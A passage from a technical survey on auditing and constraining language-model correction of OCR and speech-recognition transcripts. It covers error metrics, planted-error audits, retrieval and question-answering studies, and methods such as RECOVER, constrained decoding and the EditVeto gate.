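Ordinary code can label a model's changes as helpful, harmful or neutral. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) finds the smallest set of character changes that turns the raw text into the model's rewrite, then groups neighbouring changes into blocks. The code applies one block at a time to the raw text and recalculates the error rate against the reference. A block is helpful if the rate falls, harmful if it rises and neutral if it stays the same. Two Qwen3 models produced about 257,000 blocks on historical texts, and 38% were neutral. Many neutral changes affect only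 capitals or punctuation, which the scoring ignores.

The last step runs the final model on the correct text, the recogniser's raw output and the repaired text. The run on the correct text shows which mistakes the model makes even without upstream errors. The drop in performance from the correct text to the raw output shows how much the recogniser's errors hurt performance, and the difference between the raw and repaired texts shows whether the repairs helped.

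Pulikodan and colleagues compare correct and raw transcripts using a measure called the answer error rate. One language model writes questions from the correct transcript, a second answers them from each transcript separately, and a third counts the answers that differ in meaning. On political speeches, the largest Whisper model had a much lower word error rate than the smallest (19% against 44%), but only a slightly lower answer error rate (43% against 47%).

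On clean audiobooks, the best transcript had 2.8% of its words wrong, yet 26% of the answers differed. Some of those differences may not come from the transcript, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. An auditor can measure this variation by running the correct text twice.

### More accurate text with more hidden errors

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 words, 500 of them wrong, and low confidence scores flag 400 of the wrong words. A language model then fixes 300 errors, replaces 40 others with different wrong words, and changes 60 correct words to wrong ones. That leaves 500 − 300 + 60 = 260 wrong words, so the error rate falls from 5% to 2.6%.

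This is a clear improvement for someone who wants the gist. But if the pipeline passes on plain text, the flags disappear and all 260 errors are unmarked, up from 100. Before, a reader could get down to 100 errors by checking only the flagged words against the recording. Now the reader would have to check every word to get down to 100.

The pipeline could instead keep the flags and mark every word the model changed. Suppose the 300 fixes and the 40 wrong replacements all fell on flagged words. The other 60 flagged errors remain, so the flags and marks together cover 60 + 40 + 60 = 160 of the 260 errors.

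| | Before repair | After, plain text | After, flags and changes marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 500 | 260 | 260 |
| Wrong words with a mark | 400 | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong words without a mark | 100 | 260 | 100 |

With the marks, the reader would have to check 460 words, even though 300 of them would now be right. Real confidence scores also flag some correct words, which the example leaves out.

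An audit should have a separate line for the 40 wrong replacements, like the earlier change from "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", because a program that counts words would label them neutral.

### Documents improved and documents made worse

An average can also hide damage to individual documents. The organisers of the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* therefore added a preference score. Each document counts as +1 if correction lowered its error rate, 0 if the rate stayed the same and −1 if it rose. The score is the average:

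preference score = (documents improved − documents made worse) / all documents

If correction improves 60 documents out of 100, leaves 15 unchanged and makes 25 worse, the score is 0.35. A system that changes nothing scores 0.

The competition covered English, French and German texts from the 17th to the 20th century, and the systems worked from text alone. The table shows one run from each of three teams. The error rates are a variant of the character error rate that can't exceed 100%, however much text a model adds.

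| Team | Texts | Error rate before | Error rate after | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral | All | 2.26% | 0.50% | 0.90 |
| L3i | All | 2.26% | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| Zakaria-ENSIAS | French | 1.76% | 1.85% | 0.60 |

BnF-Mistral, a team from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, improved almost everything with a model trained on historical documents. L3i removed about a fifth of the errors, but may have made up to 32% of the documents worse. In the third row, far more documents improved than got worse, yet the total number of errors rose, so the damage to the minority must have outweighed the gains. An audit would need to report both figures to show this.

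The preference score gives correcting a single letter the same weight as repairing a whole page. The competition's scoring also ignored case and punctuation, which makes sense for search. But it therefore counts changing "−5" to "5" as no change, so an auditor of financial or medical text would need stricter rules.

### Separate counts for names, numbers and negations

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 words are numbers and a model introduces errors into ten of them. The overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but one number in ten is now wrong.

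Nguyen and Zang compare two reading errors of one letter each. Readers can easily repair "strategicallv", but they cannot tell that "ACFD" should be AGFD, the initials of an agency. In the study, a language model rated each error on a five-level scale, from cosmetic to "Reads perfectly, is false, no signal".

The model's ratings are most useful for deciding which errors to check first. Readers of English, Vietnamese or Chinese rated the same errors. Sorting the errors by the model's ratings put 81 to 92% as much damage in the top tenth of the list as sorting by the readers' ratings did. Sorting by each error's effect on the character error rate put only 29 to 55% as much there. For scoring a whole transcription, though, an ordinary error rate that ignored case and punctuation matched the readers' ratings at least as well as the model's ratings did.

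A spell-checker can't catch these errors because they can be real words. EasyOCR, a traditional recogniser, read "by" as "bv", but general vision-language models made errors such as "has" for "had". Their wrong letters formed real words far more often than chance would predict.

Negations are easy to lose, and losing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated medical consultations. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and a large Qwen3 model turned the transcripts into structured notes, with the same settings for both. In one noisy transcript, "I don't see that larger circular rash" lost its "don't". In others, "flights of stairs" became "steps", and "two hours" of pain became "two days".

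Steady background noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, from 13.6% for clean recordings. GPT-5.2 classified notes as unsafe by comparing them with physician-checked facts. The urgency level assigned to each patient in the notes hardly changed, so an audit of that field alone would have missed most of the harm.

Jiang and colleagues report negation errors, in which a finding switches between present and absent, as a separate rate. Without added noise, 19% of consultations contained at least one such error.

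For each kind of item, an auditor can count how many the reference contains, how many survive in the raw text and how many survive in the repaired text. The auditor can also catch invented names by counting items in the output that the reference doesn't contain. Experts, where available, can judge the harm directly. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label the clinical impact of each difference between what people said and what the recogniser wrote, then tuned a language model to reproduce those labels.

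A small sample contains few of these items. Even if a pipeline gets all 30 negations in a sample right, its true error rate on negations could be as high as about 10%.

### Planting errors whose answer is known

Auditors can overcome this shortage by planting errors. They start with correct text, alter chosen words and record each change. FaithC4 did this with misspelled words on printed pages, and the agent studies did it with tool results. Because the auditor knows the original, a program can count how often the model copies the error, restores the right word, writes something else or expresses doubt.

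| What the auditor plants | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling | "fivteen" for "fifteen" | Whether the model repairs easy errors |
| A plausible wrong value | "fifty" for "fifteen" | Whether it questions the value or quietly replaces it |
| A gap | The dose is missing | Whether it abstains or supplies a dose |
| A lost negation | "allergic" for "not allergic" | Whether it notices a conflict with the rest of the record |
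| Nothing | The correct text | How often it over-corrects |

Which response counts as right depends on whether the text is for, say, an archive or a search index.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the pipeline makes. Shim, Hong and Lim (2026), in *REVISE*, list common errors in scanned text: added, missing, substituted and swapped characters, wrong breaks between words, and columns read in the wrong order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, tested whether their distorted page images were realistic by having one annotator make them and another try to pick them out from naturally worn pages. They adjusted the distortions until the second annotator could no longer tell the difference.

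Planted errors, even realistic ones, show how a model reacts to an error, but the auditor still needs the ordinary sample to estimate how often that error occurs.

### Spoken questions in Korean

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) traced speech recognition errors through to the final answer. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the result with Whisper large-v3. Four language models then answered each question from a correct written passage, so only the question could contain recognition errors.

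The table shows F1 scores, which here give partial credit to answers that overlap with the correct answer. In the moderate condition, the speech was about three times as powerful as the noise. In the loudest condition, the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. The percentages in the headings are character error rates.

| Language model | Correct question | Clean speech (3%) | Moderate noise (7%) | Loudest noise (50%) | Share of score kept in loudest noise |
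|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.518 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.580 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.586 | 67% |

The four models' scores differed, but noise reduced them by similar proportions. In moderate noise, all four kept 96 or 97% of their scores. In the loudest noise, the weakest model kept the largest share. This suggests that most of the loss comes from information missing from the transcript, which a better language model can do little to recover. However, all four are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the study doesn't show how well a current model would cope.

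A small error could still change a question's meaning, because a Korean character stands for a whole syllable, and one syllable is often a meaningful part of a word. In one case, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.647 on these, compared with 0.819 on the full set of correct questions. The two sets contain different mixes of questions, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the errors' effect. About 88% of the errors were in content words, and the rest were in grammatical particles.

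The researchers also tried telling the models that the question came from a speech recogniser, might contain errors and should be read for its original intent. Averaged over the noisy conditions, the warning changed the F1 scores of the two 32-billion-parameter models by less than 0.006. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.008 and SOLAR's by 0.037. The warning didn't identify the doubtful word or supply an alternative, so it gave the models little information for correcting the error.

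Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes speech directly as input, scored higher than Whisper followed by Qwen2.5-7B at every noise level, with 0.630 against 0.518 in the loudest noise. Avoiding the transcript can't explain the whole gap, because the direct model scored 0.850 on clean speech, higher than Qwen2.5-7B scored on error-free written questions. But the direct model also kept more of its clean-speech score in the loudest noise (74% against 64%), which suggests that the sound held information the transcript had lost.

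### Scanned documents in search and question answering

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions about their documents. The system splits the documents into passages, searches for those that match the question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. A reading error can keep the search from finding the right passage, and it can also mislead the model if the passage is found.

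Zhang and colleagues measured both effects with 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images. The complete system had an F1 score of 36.1 with correct text and 31.1, or 14% lower, with text from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best document reader in the test. When they distorted the pages severely, search and answering both got nearly 50% worse for most of the models tested. The larger Qwen2-72B overcame recognition errors on only 3.5% more of the questions than Qwen2-7B did.

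The reader with the fewest character errors wasn't always the best choice. MinerU's output was closer to the correct text than Marker's, but the search found more of the needed evidence in Marker's text.

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, tested ten readers on 570 business documents, chosen to include many difficult layouts. GPT-5 wrote the answers. The table gives averages for five kinds of document.

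| Document | Reading accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pages | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Historical books, often with vertical text | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Text whose styling carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |

The two accuracy scores measure different things, so the gap within a row is only suggestive, and comparing rows is more informative. Readers did about equally well on watermarked pages and styled text, but the answers were much worse for styled text. This is partly because people wrote the styled-text questions specifically to ask about things like underlining and red notes, whereas GPT-5 generated most of the others.

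One contract in the study set a delivery deadline of sixty days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. The earlier terms, ninety days and $5,000, were still visible but crossed out. The reader copied every character correctly, so its character error rate would be zero, but it dropped the crossing-out and produced "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model couldn't identify the terms in force and attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract.

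Measuring search separately from answer accuracy shows where such a failure occurs. When text from PaddleOCR-VL replaced the correct text of styled documents, the share of evidence found by the search fell by 11 points, while answer accuracy fell by 41. The system usually still had the right passage, but the passage had lost its meaning. On extremely long or wide pages, both measures fell by 20 to 22 points, so the failure there began in the search.

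Repairing the text before the search can help. Shim and colleagues trained a small Llama model to undo the errors on their list. The share of searches that found the right document rose only from 65.8% to 66.7% on one collection, but from 25% to about 29% on a harder one. On the harder collection, a version trained only to restore column order did at least as well. When a reader mixes up two columns, all the words are still there, so a model can put them back in order.

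Whether repair improves the answers can depend on how the auditor scores them. Piryani and colleagues ran the same 513 English questions on correct, raw and repaired text. They used Gemma-2 27B, a Google model from 2024, both to repair the text and to answer the questions.

| Text | Answer matches exactly | Response contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.8% | 58.1% |
| Raw | 9.4% | 46.2% |
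| Repaired before answering | 12.3% | 43.1% |
| Raw, with the answer repaired afterwards | 9.2% | 41.3% |

Repairing the text led to more exact matches but fewer responses that contained the right answer, possibly because repair corrected the spelling of many answers but replaced some names and unusual words with wrong ones. Repairing only the answer was worse than no repair on both measures, presumably because the model no longer had the surrounding text to guide it.

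### When a later model can recover the meaning

A later model can recover what a recogniser lost if the same information appears elsewhere in its input. When a watermark obscures a few letters, the rest of the sentence is usually enough to recover them. In the Qing dynasty example, the passage was about the Qing calendar, so a stronger model might well work out what the speaker had asked.

Information is lost when two different originals would produce the same text. Suppose a contract contains both "ninety" and "sixty", with one crossed out. Once the line disappears, the text is the same whichever figure was crossed out. A model could guess that the second figure replaced the first, which is how people usually amend contracts, but it would give the same answer in both cases. Information is also lost when a speech recogniser gets wrong a dose that occurs only once in a recording, or drops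 a "not" from an otherwise ordinary sentence.

Giving a model the source page images instead of the text can improve accuracy on some documents but lower it overall. When Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-5, its accuracy on styled documents rose from 40% to 52%, but its accuracy across all document types fell from 74% to 53%.

An auditor can take each question that the system answered correctly from the correct text but wrongly from the repaired text, and ask a careful person to answer it from the raw text alone. If the person succeeds, a better model or prompt may fix the problem. Otherwise, the missing information has to come from a better recogniser or from the original recording or page.

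## Limiting what a correcting model may change

Asking a model to leave correct text alone offers limited protection. The no-correction instruction helped document readers only modestly, and worked examples don't guarantee that a model will avoid unwanted changes either. When Karamolegkou and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B three examples and had it correct DeepSeek-OCR's Arabic transcripts without the page images, it made 2,821 of 3,197 lines worse.

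A pipeline can limit a correcting model's changes at three points. Before correction, a detector picks the text the model may edit. During correction, a program restricts what the model can write. After correction, a program compares the result with the input and reverses some of the edits.

### Detecting errors before correcting them

In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tested a correcting model with no limits on what it could change. They gave DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, a short prompt to correct transcripts of Mandarin speech and accepted whatever it returned. The character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%.

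Most of the new errors were added text. In the paper's examples, one model continued a story with an invented quotation and another wrote "two" over and over. A program that rejects corrections much longer than the input, like the one in the earnings-call study, would have blocked much of this added text. But substituted characters also rose from 4.65% to 9.76%, and a length check would catch few of those.

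The researchers then put the model inside a three-stage framework:

1. The model reads each sentence and reports whether it contains an error. If it reports none, the sentence stays as it is.
2. For the other sentences, the model finds the wrong word, writes out its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and picks the one that fits. If it isn't confident in the result, it tries again, up to a fixed limit.
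3. A final check confirms that the answer has the right format and that the model completed every step. Otherwise, the original sentence stays.

In one example, the recogniser wrote "bread a new generation of bakers", and the model chose "breed" over "bled" and "brand". The framework needs no training data, only a prompt with three worked examples. The table shows the cumulative effect of adding each part.

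| Correction | Character error rate | Inserted characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.06% | 0.12% |
| Short prompt | 53.10% | 38.76% |
| With error detection | 8.19% | 2.10% |
| With the four steps | 7.05% | 0.68% |
| With repeated attempts | 4.89% | 0.27% |
| With the final check | 4.69% | 0.20% |

Detection prevented most of the damage, but the corrected transcripts were still worse than the uncorrected ones until the model could try again. The final gain over no correction was small, and the full framework used about four times as much input text as the short prompt. GPT-4o did better in the same framework, reducing the error rate to 4.32%.

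DeepSeek-V2 flagged 2,043 sentences, and the framework changed 1,568 of them. It fully corrected 383 and introduced errors into 98 that had been correct, a ratio of about four to one. Most of the other changed sentences presumably had errors both before and after.

The typical failure comes from the detector. Like the corrector, it has only the text and not the audio, so it can only flag words that seem out of place. It may flag a rare drug name that is correct and miss "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen". The recogniser's confidence scores, which do reflect the audio, can serve as the detector instead.

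A detector can also work on single words. In *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (Singh, Zaki and colleagues, 2026), a small language model hides each word in turn and estimates its probability from the surrounding text. The program flags up to five words with a probability below 1% and looks up words that sound like them. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, can only pick one of those words or keep the original. On English speech with added noise, this reduced the word error rate from 60% to 32%, compared with 39% for Fang and colleagues' framework.

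This method fails when the right word isn't among the candidates or when the recogniser dropped it. Singh and colleagues took 200 samples of each kind of error. The word error rate fell from 40% to 15% for words replaced by similar-sounding ones, but only from 73% to 71% for dropped words.

### RECOVER: replacing words only with listed names

Many pipelines have a list of the names that are likely to come up, such as a company's products or a hospital's drugs. Kumar and Sachdeva (2026), in *RECOVER*, use such a list to restrict what a correcting model may write:

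1. Whisper large-v3 transcribes each recording five times, with different amounts of randomness.
2. Code ranks the listed phrases by how closely they match the transcripts in spelling and sound, and passes up to 200 to the language model.
3. The model chooses the best of the five transcripts and proposes replacements.
4. Fixed rules discard any replacement that isn't on the list, changes only capitals or differs too much from the original.
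5. In a separate call, the language model acts as a critic and reviews the remaining edits with all five transcripts in view. If it flags a missed name, the system can make one more attempt.

The fourth step measures similarity in characters:

similarity = 1 − (character edits / length of the longer phrase)

A replacement must have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. Changing "citeva" to "cytiva", a company name, takes two edits in six characters, so the similarity is 0.67 and the replacement is allowed. Changing "star" to "cytiva" takes five edits, so the similarity is only 0.17 and the rule blocks it.

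The table shows word error rates before and after correction with GPT-4o, first for words in listed phrases and then for all words.

| Recordings | Listed phrases, before | After | All words, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 15.9% | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Air-traffic control | 42.0% | 34.6% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
| Medical speech | 15.6% | 11.9% | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 17.9% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

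On the earnings calls, the overall rate hardly moved because listed phrases made up less than 2% of the words.

A simpler system than RECOVER got slightly better results on names. Kumar and Sachdeva gave GPT-4o-mini one transcript of each earnings call and the same candidate names, with no rules or critic. The error rate on listed phrases fell to 10.6%, compared with 11.4% for RECOVER with the same model. But the simpler system changed 5.85% of the transcript, while RECOVER changed 0.21%. It also increased the number of missing words by 1,502, compared with 396 for RECOVER. The candidate list accounts for most of the gain on names, and RECOVER's restrictions protect the rest of the text.

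The fixed rules did most of the filtering, rejecting 2,297 edits on the earnings calls with GPT-4o, while the critic rejected 112. Removing the critic and the extra attempt raised the error rate on listed phrases only from 9.8% to about 10.2%, so a builder who needs faster responses could leave both out.

The method depends on how complete the list is. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the names, the relative reduction in errors fell from 28% to 8%. Adding 769 names that never occurred in the calls lowered it only from 28% to 26%. Their full list came with the test recordings, which makes the task easier than working from an ordinary company directory.

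The model typically fails by putting a listed name in the wrong place. It can replace an unlisted name with a similar one from the list, so Kumar and Sachdeva are too optimistic when they argue that a name missing from the list is a missed opportunity and not a new error. On the earnings calls, the share of spoken names that the transcript got right rose from 79.0% to 87.4%, but the share of names in the transcript that were correct fell from 92.7% to 89.8%.

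The similarity rule can't prevent this for names that are close in spelling. By the formula above, "oxyconosol" has a similarity of 0.64 to "oxiconazole", the drug the doctor named, and 0.60 to "oxycontin", the opioid that Gemini wrote. Both names would pass if they were on the hospital's list. The choice would then depend on the language model and the critic, neither of which has access to the recording.

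### Restricting each word as the model writes it

In constrained decoding, a program changes the probabilities the language model uses to choose each token, or blocks some tokens. This prevents an unwanted edit before it appears in the text.

The strictest limit is to make the correcting model choose one of the speech recogniser's candidate transcripts, as *N-best T5* (2023) does. *CantoASR* (2025), a system for Cantonese speech, uses a looser limit. It corrects each candidate separately and picks the result with the best combined score from the language model and the recogniser. This lowered the average character error rate by 6 to 10% compared with letting the model write freely. The reduction reached 15.5% when the model had to stay within a lattice, a network of the recogniser's alternative words that can combine into new sentences.

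The same approach works for data extraction. *Improved Information Extraction by Leveraging Multi-Hypothesis OCR at Inference Time* (2025) tests a method that tries a character recogniser's most likely readings until the extracted data satisfy a set of constraints. For instance, an invoice system could require that the items add up to the total. The method improved extraction on two datasets, but a correcting model trained on the same datasets made it worse. Like any method limited to the recogniser's candidates, it fails when none of them is right.

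A softer version lets the model write anything but favours text that resembles the input. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DISC*, do this for Chinese spelling, where a wrong character usually sounds or looks like the right one. For each possible character, their program calculates:

score = model's probability + 1.1 × similarity to the original character

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and combines pronunciation (70%) with shape (30%). The original character is identical to itself, so it gets the full 1.1. A replacement with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.88, so its probability has to be at least 0.22 higher than the original's before the program changes the text. At a similarity of 0.3, the gap has to be at least 0.77. Below a similarity of about 0.09, even a replacement with a probability of 1 can't displace the original.

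On a benchmark covering seven subject areas, this reduced the share of correct sentences that a correcting model altered from 11.7% to 4.5%. The share of its corrections that were right rose from 58% to 74%, while the share of faulty sentences it corrected fell from 45.1% to 42.5%. The model therefore typically fails by leaving an error in place, which is usually the safer mistake when someone will check the text later.

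The method needs the characters' pronunciations and shapes, but no retraining. Qiao and colleagues also tried fixed lists of permitted substitutions, which are simpler to build. On three test sets, similarity scores raised the average F1 from 60.6 to 63.3, while one fixed list left it almost unchanged and another lowered it to 57.0. A fixed list blocks every correction its compilers didn't foresee and treats common and rare confusions alike.

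*A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (2024) applies the noisy-channel formula. An unmodified large language model supplies the prior, and a small second model supplies the likelihood. The second model sorts each character change into one of five types, such as similar pronunciation or similar shape, and uses how often each type occurs in a small set of real errors. This gives the evidence an explicit weight, which a prompt can't guarantee.

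In *Post-OCR Correction Using Large Language Models with Constrained Decoding*, Sastre, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) used character similarity to constrain a model's corrections to typewritten documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. On more than 2,000 lines, their method had lower error rates than prompting or training the model without the constraint. Fonseca Cacho notes that they also report making fewer lines worse, but that the method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

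### EditVeto: reversing edits one block at a time

Fonseca Cacho's own system, EditVeto (November 2026), works with any correcting model because it needs only the text before and after correction. The correcting model rewrites the whole passage, a program finds the differences, and a much smaller model, called a gate, decides whether to keep or reverse each change.

Consider an invented sentence from an old shipping report.

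| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Printed page | The ship sayled from Lyme with Captain Browne |
| Recogniser's text | Tbe ship sayled from Lynie with Captain Browne |
| Model's rewrite | The ship sailed from Lynne with Captain Brown |

As in the audit described earlier, the program lines up the two texts and groups their differences into blocks. The gate has to keep or reverse each of the four blocks here as a whole. The recogniser's text has three character errors, one in "Tbe" and two in "Lynie". The table shows how many errors the text would have after each change alone, along with invented gate scores and a threshold of 0.5.

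| Block | Errors after this change alone | Gate's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbe → The | 2 | 0.97 | Keep |
| sayled → sailed | 4 | 0.20 | Reverse |
| Lynie → Lynne | 3 | 0.60 | Keep |
| Browne → Brown | 4 | 0.15 | Reverse |

The result is "The ship sayled from Lynne with Captain Browne". It has two character errors, compared with three in the recogniser's text and four in the full rewrite, but it now names the wrong town. A careful reader would have checked "Lynie" against the page, but would probably accept "Lynne" as an old spelling of Lynn, another English port.

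The gate is a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each block, it receives the proposed replacement and 60 characters of the original text on either side. It also receives a few numbers, such as the length of the change and the share of the passage that the rewrite altered. One version also receives the correcting model's confidence in the new text, but the version without it performed almost as well.

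Training the gate requires passages with correct transcripts. Fonseca Cacho used 2,402, on which two Qwen3 models produced about 160,000 helpful or harmful edits. He excluded neutral edits from training, which would include changing "Lynie" to "Lynne", so the gate has little chance to learn that replacing one error with another is dangerous.

### Why correcting only the errors made the text worse

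Before building the gate, Fonseca Cacho tested an apparently safer design. The program used the correct transcripts to mark where the recogniser had made errors, prompted Qwen3-8B for a replacement at each marked place, and left all other text unchanged. The table gives the results on a development set, measured by the competition's version of the character error rate.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
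| No correction | 2.75% |
| Replacements at the known errors only | 5.62% |
| Full rewrite | 2.47% |
| Full rewrite, keeping only edits at the known errors | 2.29% |

The model doubled the error rate even when it was told exactly where the errors were. Of its answers for the 13,167 marked places, the program discarded 5,229 because they were too long or lacked the required tags, and another 4,677 returned the original text. Only 331 of the remaining 3,261 changes matched the correct transcript. In 970 others, the model repeated the marked text and added some of the words that followed it, so those words appeared twice.

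Much of this failure comes from how the task was set up. When the model could rewrite a short stretch around each error and the program kept only the changes to the error itself, the error rate fell to 2.55%. That is better than no correction but worse than the unfiltered rewrite, for which the model had the whole passage as context. The test used only one small model and one prompt, so a stronger model might handle marked errors well.

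This result is consistent with the success of the detectors described earlier, because neither detector had to write a fragment that fit exactly into a gap. Fang and colleagues' model received whole sentences, and Singh and colleagues' model chose from a list of complete words.

Filtering a rewrite well also requires more than knowing where the errors are. The trained gate lowered the error rate more than the filter that used the true error locations. That filter would keep the new name "Lynne" because the recogniser got the town wrong, without checking whether "Lynne" is right.

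### Gains on five models and harm to the best one

Fonseca Cacho then fixed the gate's settings and tested it on the competition's texts, which had an error rate of 2.26% before correction. The gate had not been trained on output from Mistral-Small-24B or Qwen2.5-72B.

| Correcting model | Error rate without the gate | With the gate | Preference score without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
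| Qwen3-8B | 1.84% | 1.53% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.46% | 1.19% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 1.40% | 1.14% | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.58% | 1.16% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.49% | 1.06% | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The gate helped most where there was little to correct. On the cleanest German pages, Qwen2.5-72B's rewrite raised the error rate from 0.40% to 1.27%. The gate reversed some of the edits, which lowered the rate to 0.33%, slightly below the original rate. On French texts from one collection, however, the gate rejected too many good edits and made the results worse for four of the five models.

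The gate also harmed the competition winner, BnF-Mistral, raising its error rate from 0.50% to 0.65%. An invented example shows why. Suppose a gate wrongly reverses 10% of good edits and correctly reverses 80% of bad ones. If a weak model makes 600 good and 400 bad edits, the gate reverses 60 good and 320 bad. If a strong model makes 950 good and 50 bad edits, it reverses 95 good and only 40 bad. BnF-Mistral's preference score still rose because the gate prevented damage to many nearly clean pages, even though it undid useful repairs elsewhere.

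A gate helps less when the correcting model is better. In a later test, a retrained gate lowered the error rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, only from 1.14% to 1.08%. A version of that model trained for the task had an error rate of 0.72% without the gate and 0.71% with it. Anyone who adds a gate to a strong corrector should compare the results with and without it, and adjust the threshold to that model.

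### Combining limits and keeping a record

The choice depends mainly on what the pipeline has. RECOVER's approach suits a pipeline with a good list of names, and access to next-token probabilities makes constrained decoding possible. A team that receives only finished text from a hosted model can still filter the edits afterwards. Without transcripts to train a gate, it can use ordinary code to reverse any edit that changes a number, a negation or a known name, unless one of the recogniser's other candidates supports the edit. Some of the recogniser's errors will remain, but the correcting model won't add new ones in the words that matter most.

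These methods can also work together. RECOVER already restricts what the model may propose and then filters the proposals. A pipeline could add a detector before the model, so that the model never receives sentences that are probably correct.

An edit that passes the gate is still a guess, but readers can't see that unless the pipeline marks it. In the worked example, "The" and "Lynne" both passed, and on the finished page they look the same as words the recogniser read correctly. The program already has the original text, the replacement and the gate's score for each block, so it can save all three with the corrected sentence.

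## Passing confidence from one stage to the next

A near-tie between options at one stage can look like a firm decision at the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect confidence laundering in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but it sends the same query both times.

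A pipeline can prevent this by sending a record of the doubt along with the result. That helps only if the record contains the right information and the next component uses it correctly.

### What can travel with the text

| Form | What it preserves | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each word | Which words are doubtful | No alternatives, no sign of dropped words, and the scores need calibration |
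| A ranked list of transcripts | Whole alternatives and, by comparison, the places where they differ | Mostly repeated text, and no reading from outside the list |
| A network of competing words | The alternatives at each position, with a probability for each | Access to the recogniser's search, and a format that many models handle badly |
| A missing-data flag | The fact that something is absent, and where | A separate detector or an expected count, and no hint of the missing content |

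Lists and networks differ most when many words are in doubt. If ten words in a recording each have two plausible readings, there are 1,024 possible transcripts. A five-transcript list includes only five of these, while a network covers them all by storing the two readings of each word, twenty in total.

Missing words need their own flag because they have no confidence score. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) adds that ordinary confidence scores don't distinguish unclear sound from language the recogniser doesn't know. These problems need different responses, since repeating a word helps with noise but not with an unfamiliar drug name. The study proposes small detectors that use the recogniser's internal data to label each problem as a failure to hear, a failure to understand or a dropped word. For a database result, a flag for missing data can be as simple as "20 of 40 rows received".

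Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the upstream model's internal state instead. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer each question 20 times using web search, and measured how much its answers varied. The internal state predicted this variation better than the answer alone, a score or a description in words did. But they didn't test whether a later model gave better answers, and people can't read or audit an internal state.

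### Word networks as input for language models

In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (2024), Everson, Gu and colleagues turned word networks into text that a language model could read, with a slash or a vertical bar between competing words. In a question about an American football game, the network had five options for the word "total": towel, two, total, tow and tall. Removing every word with a probability below 0.3 left only "total".

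The researchers then had GPT-3.5 answer spoken questions about a written passage. Without a worked example, the model gave the exact answer 36.5% of the time from the recogniser's best transcript and at most 35.3% from a network. With one worked example, it did slightly better from the network (44.7%) than from the best transcript (43.0%). It scored 47.9% when given the correct text of the question. A smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, did worse with networks than with the best transcript, even with an example.

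A network can also lose words that the best transcript got right. The recogniser correctly transcribed a question about what certain teachers do not do, but the filtered network had "knocked" and "knock" in place of "not", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the plain transcript worked better than the network. These models are old, and a current one may handle the notation more easily.

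The text format also omits the network's probabilities for the remaining words and, unlike the network, can't show that there may have been no word at all. The 0.3 cut-off is risky for doses. If the recogniser gives "fifty" 0.75 and "fifteen" 0.25, the cut-off deletes "fifteen", and the next model receives "fifty" as if there had been no alternative.

Ranked lists are easier to use because each candidate is an ordinary sentence. A few worked examples still help, though ten were no better than three in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, the study of West Frisian.

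### Correcting only the doubtful sentences

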